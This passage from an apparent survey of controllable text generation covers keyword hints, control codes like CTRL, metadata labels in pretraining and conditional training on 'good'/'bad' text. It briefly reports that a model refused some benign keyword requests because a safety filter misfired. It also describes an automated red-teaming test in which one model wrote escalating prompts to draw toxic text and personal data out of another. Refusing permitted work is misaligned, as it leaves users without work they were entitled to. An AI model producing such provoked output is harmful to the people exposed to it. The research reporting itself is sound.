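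*Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) describes a method that needs neither a starting length nor a repeated search over lengths. Across five diffusion models and eight sets of tests, it raised the share of code that passed its tests by an average of 4.8 points over the confidence method. On prose, it gained 6.0 points on BLEU-2, a measure of how many words and word pairs match the original text. The code result is easier to interpret, because BLEU-2 penalises a good completion that uses different words.

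The method generates several candidates for each gap and then selects one. When the researchers picked the best candidate for every gap, they found that the set almost always contained a strong completion. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in selecting candidates rather than generating them.

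## Hints that name elements of the answer

The words in a hint have no set position, unlike the words a user fixes in a diffusion model. A model may leave a hinted word out, or include it in a text where it makes no sense. The simplest version of the task is lexically constrained generation, which *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025) defines as writing a sentence that uses the keywords a user supplies. Some early systems kept revising a sentence until it contained the words. Yin and colleagues instead trained models to accept hints.

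### From a hockey story to a statement

The task is to state something that a story implies but does not say. In the example, a hockey game is tied, the red team has the puck and shoots, and the last sentence is "They scored a final goal!" The model receives the story, with the sentence to base the inference on marked, and a code for the kind of relation. It should output a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the red team / are capable of / winning the game". Many other statements would also be true, so without a hint the input doesn't specify which one the user wants.

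Each hint contains one or two of the statement's three parts, so this statement has six possible hints. A program picks one at random and adds it in parentheses after the story. The role markers are new special tokens whose meaning the model learns during training. The model still has to write the whole statement, including the parts given in the hint.

Two limits discourage a model from merely copying: a hint always omits at least one part, and only about half of the training examples have one. Write $s$, $r$ and $o$ for the three parts, $x$ for the story and $h$ for the hint. Then

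$$\log p(s, r, o \mid x, h) = \log p(s \mid x, h) + \log p(r \mid x, h, s) + \log p(o \mid x, h, s, r)$$

When the hint contains the subject and relation, copying brings the first two terms close to zero. The model can reduce the third term only by using the story or what it has learned about hockey. In the examples without a hint, the model has nothing to copy for any of the terms.

But neither limit trains the model to reject a wrong hint. Every hint in training is part of the correct answer, so always copying the hinted parts gives the lowest loss.

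The equation also shows that a hint does more than a prefix when it names something that comes later in the statement. Given the hint "winning the game", the model has to generate a subject that suits an object it hasn't generated yet. "The red team / are capable of" opens the statement, so the model will already have generated those words when it predicts the object, and a user could supply them as a prefix instead.

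### What the tests of hinting measured

Yin and colleagues used two datasets of short stories, mostly about five sentences long. On GLUCOSE, the model writes one statement about the story and one general version of it, such as "People_A score / causes or enables / People_A win the game". Each has a subject, a relation and an object, and a hint can contain up to five of these six parts. On ParaCOMET, the model writes only the object.

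This undermines the first limit on ParaCOMET, where the input already contains the subject and relation. Half of the possible hints contain the object, which is the entire answer, and the rest only repeat the input. Yin and colleagues note that the object is all a hint can add in this setup, and suggest that this may be why the results with and without hints are so close.

BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, measured how closely the outputs matched the correct statements. The models, GPT-2 and T5, are small and date from 2019.

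| Model and dataset | BLEU, ordinary training | BLEU, training with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ParaCOMET | 42.4 | 43.5 |
| T5, ParaCOMET | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| T5, GLUCOSE | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Only the GPT-2 gain is statistically significant. The researchers added these random hints only during training, so the scores mainly show that learning to use hints does not make a model worse at the ordinary task.

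In a separate test of control on GLUCOSE, the researchers gave the models a hint containing the subject, or the subject and relation, of one or both statements and computed the overlap between the hint and the output. T5 trained without hints scored between 51 and 67 BLEU, depending on what the hint contained. The versions trained with hints scored between 99.7 and 100.

The gap is large, but the hints came from the correct answers in the test data, so a model that ignored them would often write something similar. This probably explains why the untrained model scored above 50. That model had also never learned what the role markers mean. The test shows that hint training works, but not that it works better than, say, asking an instruction-tuned model to use the same words. It also doesn't show what a model does with a false or irrelevant hint.

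Colon-Hernandez, Lieberman and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Transformer Language Models for Contextual Commonsense Inference*, a companion paper from the same project, printed a few samples that bear on this. The model had to name a feeling that the final goal causes:

| Hint | Statement about the story |
|---|---|
| None | They scored a final goal / causes / they feel happy |
| Subject: "the red team scores the final goal" | The red team scores the final goal / causes / the red team feel happy |
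| Subject: "the blue team does not score the final goal" | The blue team does not score the final goal / causes / the blue team feel disappointment |
| Object: "a child" | They scored a final goal / causes / a child feels happy |

The story mentions neither a blue team nor a child. It is fair to guess that the opposing team was disappointed, but nothing in the story supports the happy child. The model used both hints, as expected from its training. Two samples are too few to show how often this happens.

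Human ratings don't clearly show whether hint training improves the statements. Yin and colleagues had three people rate statements for 75 test items on a five-point scale. The average rose from 3.77 for ordinary T5 to 3.90 for the version trained with hints, but the share rated at least plausible fell from 98.7 to 96.1 percent, a difference of about two statements. In the companion study, with 100 items per dataset, the hinted version had a lower average rating in three of four comparisons. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues noticed that identical or very similar statements sometimes got completely different ratings, so small differences in either study mean little.

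Yin and colleagues also tried automatically replacing words in the hints with synonyms or antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and adding a token to mark the change. "The red team" became "the red squad" with a synonym and "the red individual" with an antonym. On ParaCOMET, synonyms raised T5's BLEU score from 39.6 with plain hints to 40.7, while antonyms lowered it to 38.7. On GLUCOSE, all the variants scored within half a point of each other. Control stayed near 100 percent, but the test measured overlap with the words in the hint, so it couldn't show whether a model given "squad" as a synonym would write about the team.

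### Withholding part of a text and feeding it back

In *CoCon*, Chan, Ong and colleagues (2020) used any piece of text as a hint, from a single word to a passage, without needing to mark its parts. They kept GPT-2 frozen and trained one extra block, inserted after the seventh of GPT-2's 24 layers. The first seven layers process the hint and the text so far separately. In the block, each position of the text can attend to the hint as well as to earlier positions, and the remaining layers turn the result into next-token probabilities.

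For training data, they took 30-token pieces of text that GPT-2 had written and cut each one after 8 to 12 tokens. Call the opening $a$ and the rest $b$. The model continues from $a$, while the block receives $b$ as the hint and has to help the model reproduce it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(b_i \mid a, b_{<i}, \text{hint} = b)$$

Here the hint is the complete target, so the block could look up the next word in it. To prevent this, the researchers hid from each position the one hint token it has to predict. The block can still attend to all the other hint tokens, including later ones.

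With this loss alone, the hint always comes from the same text as the opening, but a user may want to combine a hint and an opening that don't obviously go together. Another loss, cycle reconstruction, therefore uses two texts, such as the knife review and a text about the weather. The model first continues the weather opening, with the end of the knife review as the hint. That continuation then becomes the hint for the knife review's opening, and the correct output is the review's original ending. The model can recover that ending reliably only if the weather continuation kept the ending's content.

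Two more losses help maintain the quality of the writing. One trains the model with an empty hint, so that it still learns to continue the opening fluently. The other trains a second network to distinguish CoCon's outputs from training texts by their internal representations, and trains the block to make those representations indistinguishable.

To test the result, Chan and colleagues took openings and hints of 5, 10 or 20 tokens from different texts and generated 100 tokens each time. They measured overlap with the hint using METEOR, another word-matching score, and estimated fluency by perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability.

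| Version | Overlap with the hint (METEOR) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the hint | 6.1 | 105.7 |
| CoCon | 21.5 | 70.8 |
| Without cycle reconstruction | 23.9 | 150.8 |
| Without the empty-hint loss | 26.8 | 73.2 |
| Without the second network | 27.2 | 68.7 |

Removing cycle reconstruction put slightly more of the hint into the text but more than doubled the perplexity. Perplexity is a crude measure, since ordinary web text scored 185.8, but the hints also fit less smoothly into the samples. The second network seems to have made the results worse overall, because the version without it had more overlap, lower perplexity and higher fluency ratings from human raters.

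Short hints can also steer the whole text. When the hint was "is perfect" or "is horrible", a classifier found the intended sentiment in 98.9 percent of CoCon's texts, compared with 81.1 percent for CTRL with its control codes. However, human raters scored CoCon's texts lower for fluency, at 3.30 against 3.83 for CTRL's. In one sample, the researchers combined "is perfect" and "Scientist" with a phrase about officials who expect 5,800 submerged objects. The output shows traces of the hints, such as "a perfect match", but hardly makes sense. It goes on to mention hundreds of kilograms of clay that someone might throw onto the ocean.

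One hint can also weaken the effect of another. In one experiment, supplying a longer passage alongside a topic word reduced the share of texts on the right topic from 90.4 to 46.2 percent.

### Keywords for summaries

A summary can be checked against its source document, while an invented continuation has no such standard of truth. In *CTRLsum*, He, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise an article with a list of keywords in front of it. To make the list, a program finds the sentences in the article that overlap most with a human-written reference summary. It then keeps the words and phrases that those sentences share with the summary, leaving out duplicates and common words such as "the". The list retains most of the summary's content words, so the model learns to rely on the keywords.

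Without a countermeasure, the model learned to rely so heavily on the keyword list that it rarely used a word that wasn't in it, so the researchers randomly dropped some keywords during training. This differs from signal dropout because the rest of the list remains, and the model has to add whatever is missing.

Keywords taken from the reference summary reveal a great deal about it. With them, CTRLsum scored 64.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. With keywords that a program predicted from the article alone, it scored 45.7, slightly more than the 44.2 that the same kind of model scored without keywords. In real use there is no reference summary, so the keywords have to be predicted or supplied by the user.

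Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *GSum*, found the same gap with four kinds of hint: highlighted sentences from the article, keywords, subject–relation–object triples, and summaries of similar articles. Highlighted sentences worked best, scoring 55.2 when chosen using the reference summary and 43.8 when chosen without it, compared with 41.6 for no hints. Triples and retrieved summaries helped only when chosen using the reference.

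Training on predicted hints would match real use better, but it removed the benefit. A model trained that way scored 41.6 with predicted sentences, the same as without any. Dou and colleagues suspect that the predicted sentences were too loosely related to the reference for the model to learn to depend on them. But training on hints reliable enough for a model to learn to use them also teaches it to follow hints that are wrong.

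CTRLsum's strongest results are for requests that name a person, place or organisation. In a test that requested every such name in 100 news articles, one at a time, the summary mentioned the requested name 94.8 percent of the time. Summaries written without a request mentioned it 29.0 percent of the time. In a second sample of 100 articles, human judges found 99 percent of the summaries factually correct when the requested name was important to the article and 100 percent when it was not.

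So hints and accuracy can go together, but every requested name came from the article, so a model that relies on its keywords could write something true about each. Nobody requested a summary about a person the article doesn't mention, which would be the equivalent of the child in the hockey story.

In one of GSum's samples, the model followed its hint and wrote fluent but false content. The article is about Nathan Dailo, a father in Sydney who gets his baby to sleep by stroking his face with tissue paper. The hint, a summary found by searching for similar articles, was about a mother of two from Dorset who had won an award for photographing children. The model began its own summary with a "mother-of-two from sydney" who has won that award, then went on to Dailo's video. On average, though, hints improved faithfulness. People rated the faithfulness of 100 summaries at 2.12 out of 3 without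 hints and between 2.30 and 2.39 with them, and even retrieved summaries used as hints led to a score of 2.31.

CTRLsum also allows a direct comparison of keywords with control codes and prefixes. The researchers requested longer summaries by supplying more keywords, and the correlation between requested and actual length was 0.53. For a model trained with a control code for length, the correlation was about zero. The researchers suggest that a good summariser can already predict the length from the article, so the code added little information during training, as the limit set by mutual information would imply. Prefixes such as "a summary focused on [name] is:" worked less well than keywords, but a prefix was the better starting point for listing a paper's contributions, where the researchers supplied the same words as both prefix and keywords.

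### Required words in current models

Users can now ask general-purpose models in an ordinary prompt to include keywords, and tests of this have had to become much harder. In the business-report experiment from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), the best of 20 models included 68 percent of 500 required words. The words came from company filings, and a program searched for exact matches. Models sometimes wrote a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability", but when many words were required, most of their errors were omissions.

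A rerun in May 2026 gave very different results. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), several new models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had to extend the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. In most tests with up to 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize also reran three of the 2025 models and got results close to the original ones, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the improvement.

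Even at 99 percent, about 50 of the 5,000 words are missing. Models also failed in new ways at this scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words in the list.

These results don't contradict Eliav's much lower ones, because that test included harder rules. Scores also depend on how replies are checked. Kutomanov describes an experiment with ten instructions at once, in which a judge model counted 66 percent of replies as fully correct and a program counted only 21 percent. Even with a text search, someone has to decide whether "knives" counts as "knife". Lorandi and Belz averaged four keyword scores. One counts texts with at least one of four keywords, another requires all four, and two accept other forms of the same word.

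### When the words are there and the text is still wrong

Searching a text for a keyword doesn't show whether the keyword is used sensibly. For example, "Knife, job: this product is good" would pass a search for "knife" and "job". *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) therefore also compares the generated texts with reference texts that use the keywords in a relevant way. Some older methods included the keywords more often than the paper's new method did, but their texts were less similar to the references and less fluent. In *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), several ways of sampling from diffusion models each included an average of 3.6 to 3.7 of four required words, but the perplexity of the texts differed considerably.

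Jaroslawicz and colleagues had a model rate the coherence of the business reports, and for most of the 20 models the ratings hardly fell as the list of required words grew. But reports by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini dropped below the researchers' threshold for a plausible report. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. Grok-3 wrote reports of similar length that remained coherent. Arize also checked coherence but published only the word counts, so it is unclear how well a report with 5,000 required words reads.

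Hints that supply facts pose the same problem as hints that supply words. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored each requirement separately. The models correctly reported the features they were given in 93 to nearly 100 percent of cases and almost never contradicted themselves, but they avoided unsubstantiated superlatives, as required, only 66 to 79 percent of the time. Given "four-inch blade" for the knife review, a model like these would almost certainly mention the blade, and might well add, without support, that it is the sharpest on the market.

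## Control codes for source, topic and task

Machine translation researchers used control codes before anyone applied them to general language models. They did so because one sentence often has several correct translations. The English "you" can become the informal "du" or the formal "Sie" in German, and the English text rarely shows which one the reader expects. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, automatically detected the form in each German training sentence and added a matching politeness token to the English one. They left the token out of some examples, an early case of signal dropout. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2017), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, put a token for the desired language before each source sentence so that one model could translate into many languages.

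Ficler and Goldberg (2017) used several codes at once in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*. Their model generated film reviews from settings for theme, sentiment, length and style, such as whether the review should sound professional.

### A domain code on every sequence

Keskar and colleagues extended the method to general text in 2019. Their model, CTRL, had 1.63 billion parameters, more than any other publicly released language model at the time. Its 140 GB of training text included Wikipedia in four languages, Project Gutenberg books, posts from 45 Reddit forums, news, Amazon reviews, translated parliamentary and UN documents, and question-answer pairs.

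A domain code names the source of a text, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews". Every training sequence starts with one, so even a passage from the middle of a long novel carries the code "Books". Other codes, such as the star rating of a review, are part of the text itself, often at the start of a document. When a long document is split into several sequences, such a code may appear in only one of them. The model learns to predict these inner codes along with the rest of the text, which is why CTRL could add "Rating: 4.0" to the knife review without being asked.

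Some codes set a task. For a translation, the user writes the code "Translation", an English sentence and the word "French:", and the model fills in the French. For a question, the user writes the code "Questions" and then the question in a fixed format. Keskar and colleagues found that these codes constrain the output most. They resemble a prefix, since much of their effect probably comes from the model completing a template it has seen many times.

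### One opening, several codes

The clearest demonstrations in the CTRL paper keep the opening fixed and change only the code. The opening "A knife" leads to a four-star review under "Reviews" and, under "Horror", to a scene in which a knife comes through a hole and someone screams. "My neighbor is" becomes a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and, under "Legal", a request for advice about a neighbour who is threatening to sue over a swimming pool. The code doesn't keep the text consistent, though. In the relationships sample, the writer calls the neighbour a jerk and then describes the neighbours as "really nice people".

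Web addresses allow finer control because they contain a publisher, a date and often a short description of the page. Users can invent an address that follows the usual pattern. All of these pages are fictitious:

| Site and date in the address | Description in the address | What CTRL wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, September 2007 | US president meets British PM | George W. Bush and Tony Blair |
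| CNN, September 2014 | US president meets British PM | Barack Obama and David Cameron |
| CNN, September 2018 | US president meets British PM | Donald Trump and Theresa May |
| CNN, September 2018 | Star spotted | An unusually bright object in space |
| ET Online, September 2018 | Star spotted | The actor Winona Ryder in New York |

The first sample contains a mistake, because Blair had left office in June 2007. The date steered the model towards people in the news around that time, whether or not they held office on that day.

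The researchers also tried combinations that were missing from the training data. Besides mixing the codes for a diet forum and translation, they gave the model the code for a politics forum and an opening in French. The model wrote a French post about American immigration policy, with a title and a body like a Reddit post.

All of this evidence consists of sample texts, with no count of how often the model followed a code. The generation method that Keskar and colleagues recommend makes the samples harder to interpret, because it takes the most likely token at almost every step, with a penalty for tokens already in the text. A sample produced this way shows which continuation ranks first under a code, but not how much the code changed the probabilities. The later CoCon study measured control of sentiment and found that CTRL's texts usually had the intended sentiment.

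### Working back from a text to its source

A model that gives the probability of a text under each code can also be run in reverse. Writing $c$ for a domain code and $y$ for a finished text, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid y) \propto p(y \mid c)\, p(c)$$

The user computes the probability of the text under each code, multiplies it by $p(c)$, the prior probability of that source, and ranks the results.

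The choice of $p(c)$ can change which source is most likely. Suppose a sentence about a landlord is 20 times likelier under the code for a legal-advice forum than under the code for general web pages, but the web pages make up 100 times as much of the training data. If $p(c)$ is each source's share of the data, the web pages are 5 times as likely as the forum to be the source. If $p(c)$ is the same for every source, the forum is 20 times as likely as the web pages. Keskar and colleagues found that using the shares favoured large sources too heavily, so they treated all sources as equally likely.

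For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", CTRL ranked forums on legal advice, personal finance and frugal living highest. For the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet, it ranked Project Gutenberg first. But small changes in the text can change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, CTRL ranked a forum for unpopular opinions first and one for conspiracy theories second. Without the full stop, the top two were forums for simple explanations and for science. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking does not indicate whether a statement is true.

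A model trained without source labels infers a text's source implicitly, as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example from Castillo and colleagues. CTRL's users can compute that inference explicitly with the ranking, or override it by choosing a code. If the codes didn't affect the model's probabilities, every source would get the same score, so sensible rankings are indirect evidence that they do. However, the CTRL paper lists only nine examples.

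### Labels as a way to learn faster

CTRL always requires a domain code. Gao and colleagues wanted a model that also works without one and learns more from the same amount of text. Their method, MeCo, labels text with its domain name for the first 90 percent of training, then uses unlabelled text for the rest, a phase called the cooldown.

At 1.6 billion parameters, the MeCo model averaged 56.7 on the ten tests of knowledge and reasoning after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that average, so MeCo used 33 percent less data. On equal data, MeCo scored higher than ordinary training by 1.0 point at this size, 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 points at 3 billion and 8 billion. It also did better than ordinary training on two other collections of web text.

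The saving applies only to test scores. On perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, the MeCo model scored 13.3, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 13.2 and clearly worse than the 12.9 of the model trained on more data.

The cooldown is essential because a model trained only on labelled pages does much worse when the labels are missing. Two tests account for about three quarters of the drop in its average score. It scored 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary model. On the harder of two science tests, it scored 28.8, compared with 42.7. Most of its other scores fell by only a few points. Cooldowns of 10 and 20 percent worked equally well, but a 30 percent cooldown produced a smaller gain.

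To estimate the noise in their single runs, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of ordinary training with three different sets of data, and the averages ranged from 55.5 to 55.7. This small spread probably understates the noise, because the three runs shared their starting parameters and the first nine tenths of their data.

### Choosing an address at generation

Putting a web address in front of a prompt can steer the same model. Gao and colleagues made up an address to suit each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and didn't try alternatives.

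| Training | Average without an address | Average with an invented address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The difference of 1.0 in the first column measures faster learning, since neither model has a label to follow. The steering effect is the change along each row, which is only 0.5 points for MeCo and 0.1 for ordinary training. Each test has about 1,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a ten-test average a standard error of roughly half a point. Comparing two results on the same questions is more precise, but a gain of 0.5 from a single trained model is still weak evidence. The effect also varied by test. The address raised MeCo's score on TruthfulQA from 38.5 to 40.1 but lowered its score on the easier science test from 75.7 to 74.2.

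Addresses made a bigger difference when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The factmonster.com address raised the score by 6.2 points, while the 4chan address lowered it by only 1.1. An address containing "fact" may also help the model recognize the task as a quiz, as worked examples do. That would explain why addresses have less effect when the prompt includes examples.

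To measure toxicity, the researchers drew 4,096 short texts from each model with no opening and scored them with a classifier. The address en.wikipedia.org lowered the average score for both models, and more for MeCo. The reduction was several-fold compared with ordinary generation. The ordinary model had seen web addresses inside pages, so a little steering was to be expected. Since the texts had no opening, nothing else in the context could counteract the address.

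Labels need meaningful parts to steer a model towards something new, but not to speed up learning. Random strings sped up learning just as much as the real domain names they replaced. But a user who makes up factquizmaster.com relies on the model having learned what words such as "fact" and "quiz" suggest about a site. With random strings, the user could pick a group that existed in training, but a newly invented string would mean nothing.

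### When labels speed up learning

Other researchers have had mixed results. In the experiment by Higuchi and colleagues on artificial grammars, the harm that labels did on short prompts depended on how many of the five choices they revealed. This table gives the percentage of strings that a model completed grammatically, without labels at test time:

| Choices revealed by the training labels | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
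|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Labels that revealed one choice did almost no harm on 5-token prompts and helped on longer ones, unlike labels that revealed everything. Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels with much more detail than a typical prompt would reveal. The harm may be milder on real text, because a web address only hints at what a page is like, whereas their labels identify the grammar exactly.

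Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested this on web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational text, with labels on a random 90 percent of the documents. The labels were the full web address, a quality score, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format, such as a knowledge article about health. These are the averages on nine tests, again without labels at test time:

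| Label in training | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, with MeCo's cooldown | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the URL helped, and only when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, the model trained with URLs matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40 percent fewer than the ordinary model used. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi think this supports Higuchi and colleagues, because longer prompts reveal more about the kind of text. That is plausible, but worked examples also show the format of the answer.

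Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi failed to reproduce MeCo's gain. In their experiment, mixing in the unlabelled documents throughout training worked clearly better than saving them for the end, whereas Gao and colleagues had found a slight advantage in saving them. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain this. Both teams found that addresses speed up learning, so they disagree mainly about when to leave them out.

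### How detailed a label has to be

In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure of the other labels to a lack of detail. The earlier quality score had only three values in this dataset, because the dataset's makers had already removed the worst pages. Fan and colleagues kept one more digit of the score. For topic and format, they replaced the 576 fixed categories with free-form descriptions written by a language model. They also tried placing each label after the text, where the model being trained has to predict it.

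| Label | Possible values | Average, label before the text | Average, label after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Nearly one per page | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, coarse | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, fine | About 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | Unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Ordinary training scored 46.7. When labels were placed before the text, the finer version of each did better than the coarse one, and the fine quality score saved as much data as the web address. The advantage of finer labels also helps to reconcile the earlier studies, because the topics that worked for Gao and colleagues were free descriptions of two or three words, while those that failed for Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi were fixed categories.

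However, the number of possible values can't fully explain which labels help. The fine quality score has about 26 values and helped, while the coarse topics have 576 and did not. Detail seems to matter within one kind of label, but something else must explain the differences between kinds. The benefits of good labels also don't add up when the labels are combined. A model given both the address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but finished about level with ordinary training.

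Another result suggests that part of the gain doesn't depend on the added tokens carrying information. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five new tokens in front of most texts, and the model averaged 47.1 even though these tokens can't distinguish one text from another. The model had learned to attend to them differently depending on the quality of the text that followed, so it may have used them to keep track of something it had inferred.

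The scores are also less certain than they look. The researchers trained three models for every setting that beat ordinary training and averaged the results, which makes it less likely that a setting won by chance. But the ordinary model's scores are the same as in the earlier paper, and if those were low by chance, every label would look better than it is.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the advice to keep labels coarse, but prompt length may explain the conflict. The scores in *Beyond URLs* match the earlier paper's tests with five worked examples, and such prompts give a model plenty of text from which to infer the missing label. On the artificial grammars, detailed labels were harmful when the prompt was very short. Testing the models with fine labels on short prompts would help settle the question.

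The difference between learning and steering is clearest when the labels come after the text. The free descriptions worked equally well in either position, but a label after the text can't influence how the model writes it. It trains the model to identify directly the kind of text it has just read, which CTRL did by comparing probabilities. The model with fine-grained quality scores did this very accurately, but its average hardly rose. The researchers suspect it had specialised too much in predicting the score.

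### Labels that steer without speeding up learning

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, by contrast, topic and format labels didn't speed up learning, but a suitable label at test time raised the average score of the model trained with them from 46.7 to 47.5. Web addresses gave the model trained with them a smaller gain, from 47.8 to 48.3, but it still scored higher because it had learned more during training.

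Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also had their models continue 50 openings about health and 50 about history, and GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10. They compared each model trained with labels against the ordinary model, giving both the same label as text. When the label was simply placed before the opening, the models trained with labels were rated higher in only three of the six comparisons. For history, adding a topic label lowered the rating of the model trained on such labels from 5.35 to 5.23 and raised the ordinary model's from 5.19 to 5.95.

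The advantage appeared once the researchers gave the label more weight than normal. The models trained with labels then won five of the six comparisons, and topic labels gave the largest margins (9.07 to 7.66 for health and 7.15 to 6.04 for history). So the claim that topics are good for steering depends largely on this extra weighting. The ratings also measure control only indirectly, because GPT-4o judged coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. A text could score well on all four without resembling the kind of article the label named.

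Strong steering can also make a text less accurate. With extra weight on the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and X-rays. The address changed the subject to medicine as intended, but insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg.

A better test of steering uses questions whose correct answer depends on the label. *MAPLE* (2026) does this with news from different places, where a question can have several valid answers and the label determines which one is correct. Including the labels in pretraining gave a "modest but consistent" benefit over supplying them only with the question. The web address probably provided most of the information, since it can reveal the country, region and outlet. The same design could use publication dates, for example by asking who the president is and varying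 the date. That would be a more objective check on CTRL's news samples than judging whether they look right.

### Labels in a production model

The Chinese developer StepFun used labels at a much larger scale in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). The model has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token, and StepFun trained it on about 17.6 trillion tokens before specialising it further. Each pretraining example starts with a readable string that gives its content type (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source.

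For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun included the label string in the loss, so the model also learned to predict the labels. After that, StepFun kept the string in front of the text but excluded it from the loss, reasoning that the model had already learned to use the labels and that all further training could go to the text itself. Gao and colleagues left labels out of the loss from the start.

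StepFun says the strings are meant to speed up learning, but its description of them includes no comparison with a model trained without them and no mention of a cooldown. Later training on conversations may serve the same purpose as a cooldown if those examples carry no labels, since the finished model works without them. The strings are simple enough for a user of the pretrained model to write by hand, much as CTRL's users did, but StepFun reports no test of whether this steers the output.

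## Codes for quality, length and reasoning effort

StepFun's strings describe where a text came from and what it is about. Developers can also measure a property of the text itself, such as its politeness or length, and use the result as a control code.

### Good and bad sentences

Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence or line of code "good" or "bad", trained small models on the labelled text, and then asked for "good" text. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Separate models learned to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal data such as names and phone numbers, and to follow the official Python style guide.

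They compared five ways of using the same scores, with ordinary training as the baseline:

| Method | What it does with low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Keeps it and labels it "bad" | Large improvement, little loss of general ability |
| Filtering | Discards documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Best or second-best scores, but the largest loss of ability on two of the three tasks |
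| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of its tokens | Large improvement for toxicity, slight for code style |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss | Slight improvement, clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives text less weight if it scores below the model's own estimate | About the same as reward-weighted regression |

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model write 4,096 texts without an opening to continue. A classifier's average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one trained with labels, about 13 times lower. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so any toxic text it overlooks could count as good in both training and testing. The score was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered it further.

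Conditional training made the vocabulary of the generated texts somewhat less varied, and the resulting model did worse than the ordinary one on programming problems. Filtering did at least as well on those problems.

In a harder test, another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The labelled model's scores for toxicity and personal data stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they rose over the rounds, with no clear sign of levelling off. A determined adversary can therefore still obtain bad text, although the "good" label makes it much rarer.

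### Why label bad text instead of deleting it

By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the labels perfectly gives a sentence $y$ the probability

$$p(y \mid \text{good}) = p(y)\,\frac{p(\text{good} \mid y)}{p(\text{good})}$$

If 95 percent of sentences are good, the fraction is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for any sentence, and zero for one that is certainly bad. The label therefore removes bad sentences and barely changes the probability of the rest. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that alignment in general can be seen this way, with the pretrained model as the prior and people's preferences as the evidence.

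A model trained on labelled text can learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from bad sentences without imitating them when the user asks for "good". Training only on the good sentences looks simpler and would aim at the same distribution, but the model would have less text to learn from. Filtering in this experiment also removed whole documents, including their good sentences.

Deleting bad text from the training data also leaves a model unprepared for bad text in its input, because it has seen no examples of polite sentences that follow insults. If every sentence is labeled instead, the data include such examples, with the polite sentences marked "good", so the model can learn to continue politely after an insult.

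Korbak and colleagues also tested whether developers could add the labels later in training. They took ordinary models that had seen half or nine tenths of the data and used labels only for the remainder. The model trained with labels throughout wrote 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for labels in the last half and 2.3 for labels in the last tenth. The models that started using labels late also saw fewer labelled sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of starting early from that of having more labels.

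### A tag that the model predicts

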